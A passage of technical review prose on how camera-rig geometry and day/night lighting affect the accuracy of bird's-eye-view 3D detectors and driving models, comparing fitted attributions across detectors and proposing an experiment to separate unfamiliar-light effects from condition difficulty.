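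Attributions to camera geometry disagree mostly because some are fitted weights per metre and others are losses caused by an actual change of rig. The detector also matters, because the ranking of rigs depends on position for PETR and on field of view for BEVDet and BEVFusion. However, fitting each detector separately may exaggerate such differences. When Bader and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, the shared formula ranked new rigs almost as well as the separate fits for most detectors, and much better for Fast-BEV, whose own fit had failed. The rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.74 for PETR and from 0.72 to 0.71 for BEVDet, but rose from 0.10 to 0.59 for Fast-BEV. The shared formula still can't pass the swap check, because the distance between two rigs is the same in both directions and so it always predicts equal losses.

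For day and night, the model and the data both contribute. Mallak and Maalouf report an average loss of 31.0% from day to night and 67.4% from night to day. The night-to-day figure probably comes from a different group of models, because the single-condition training sets in their comparison of training data are all daytime ones. The loss at night varies so much between models that this alone could explain the difference between the two figures. They are therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar light causes an average loss of about 49%, or that night is the easier condition.

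The daytime and night-time recordings in VISTA also show different roads, and the studies test different things. Amini and colleagues trained on both day and night drives, so their higher crash rate by day shows that the daytime recordings are harder when both conditions are familiar. A day-trained model tested at night is also affected by unfamiliar darkness. To separate these effects, a tester could train one architecture twice, once on day drives and once on night drives, and test both versions on the same road in both conditions. The average of the two inference gaps would measure the effect of unfamiliar light, and half their difference would measure how much harder night is than day on that road.
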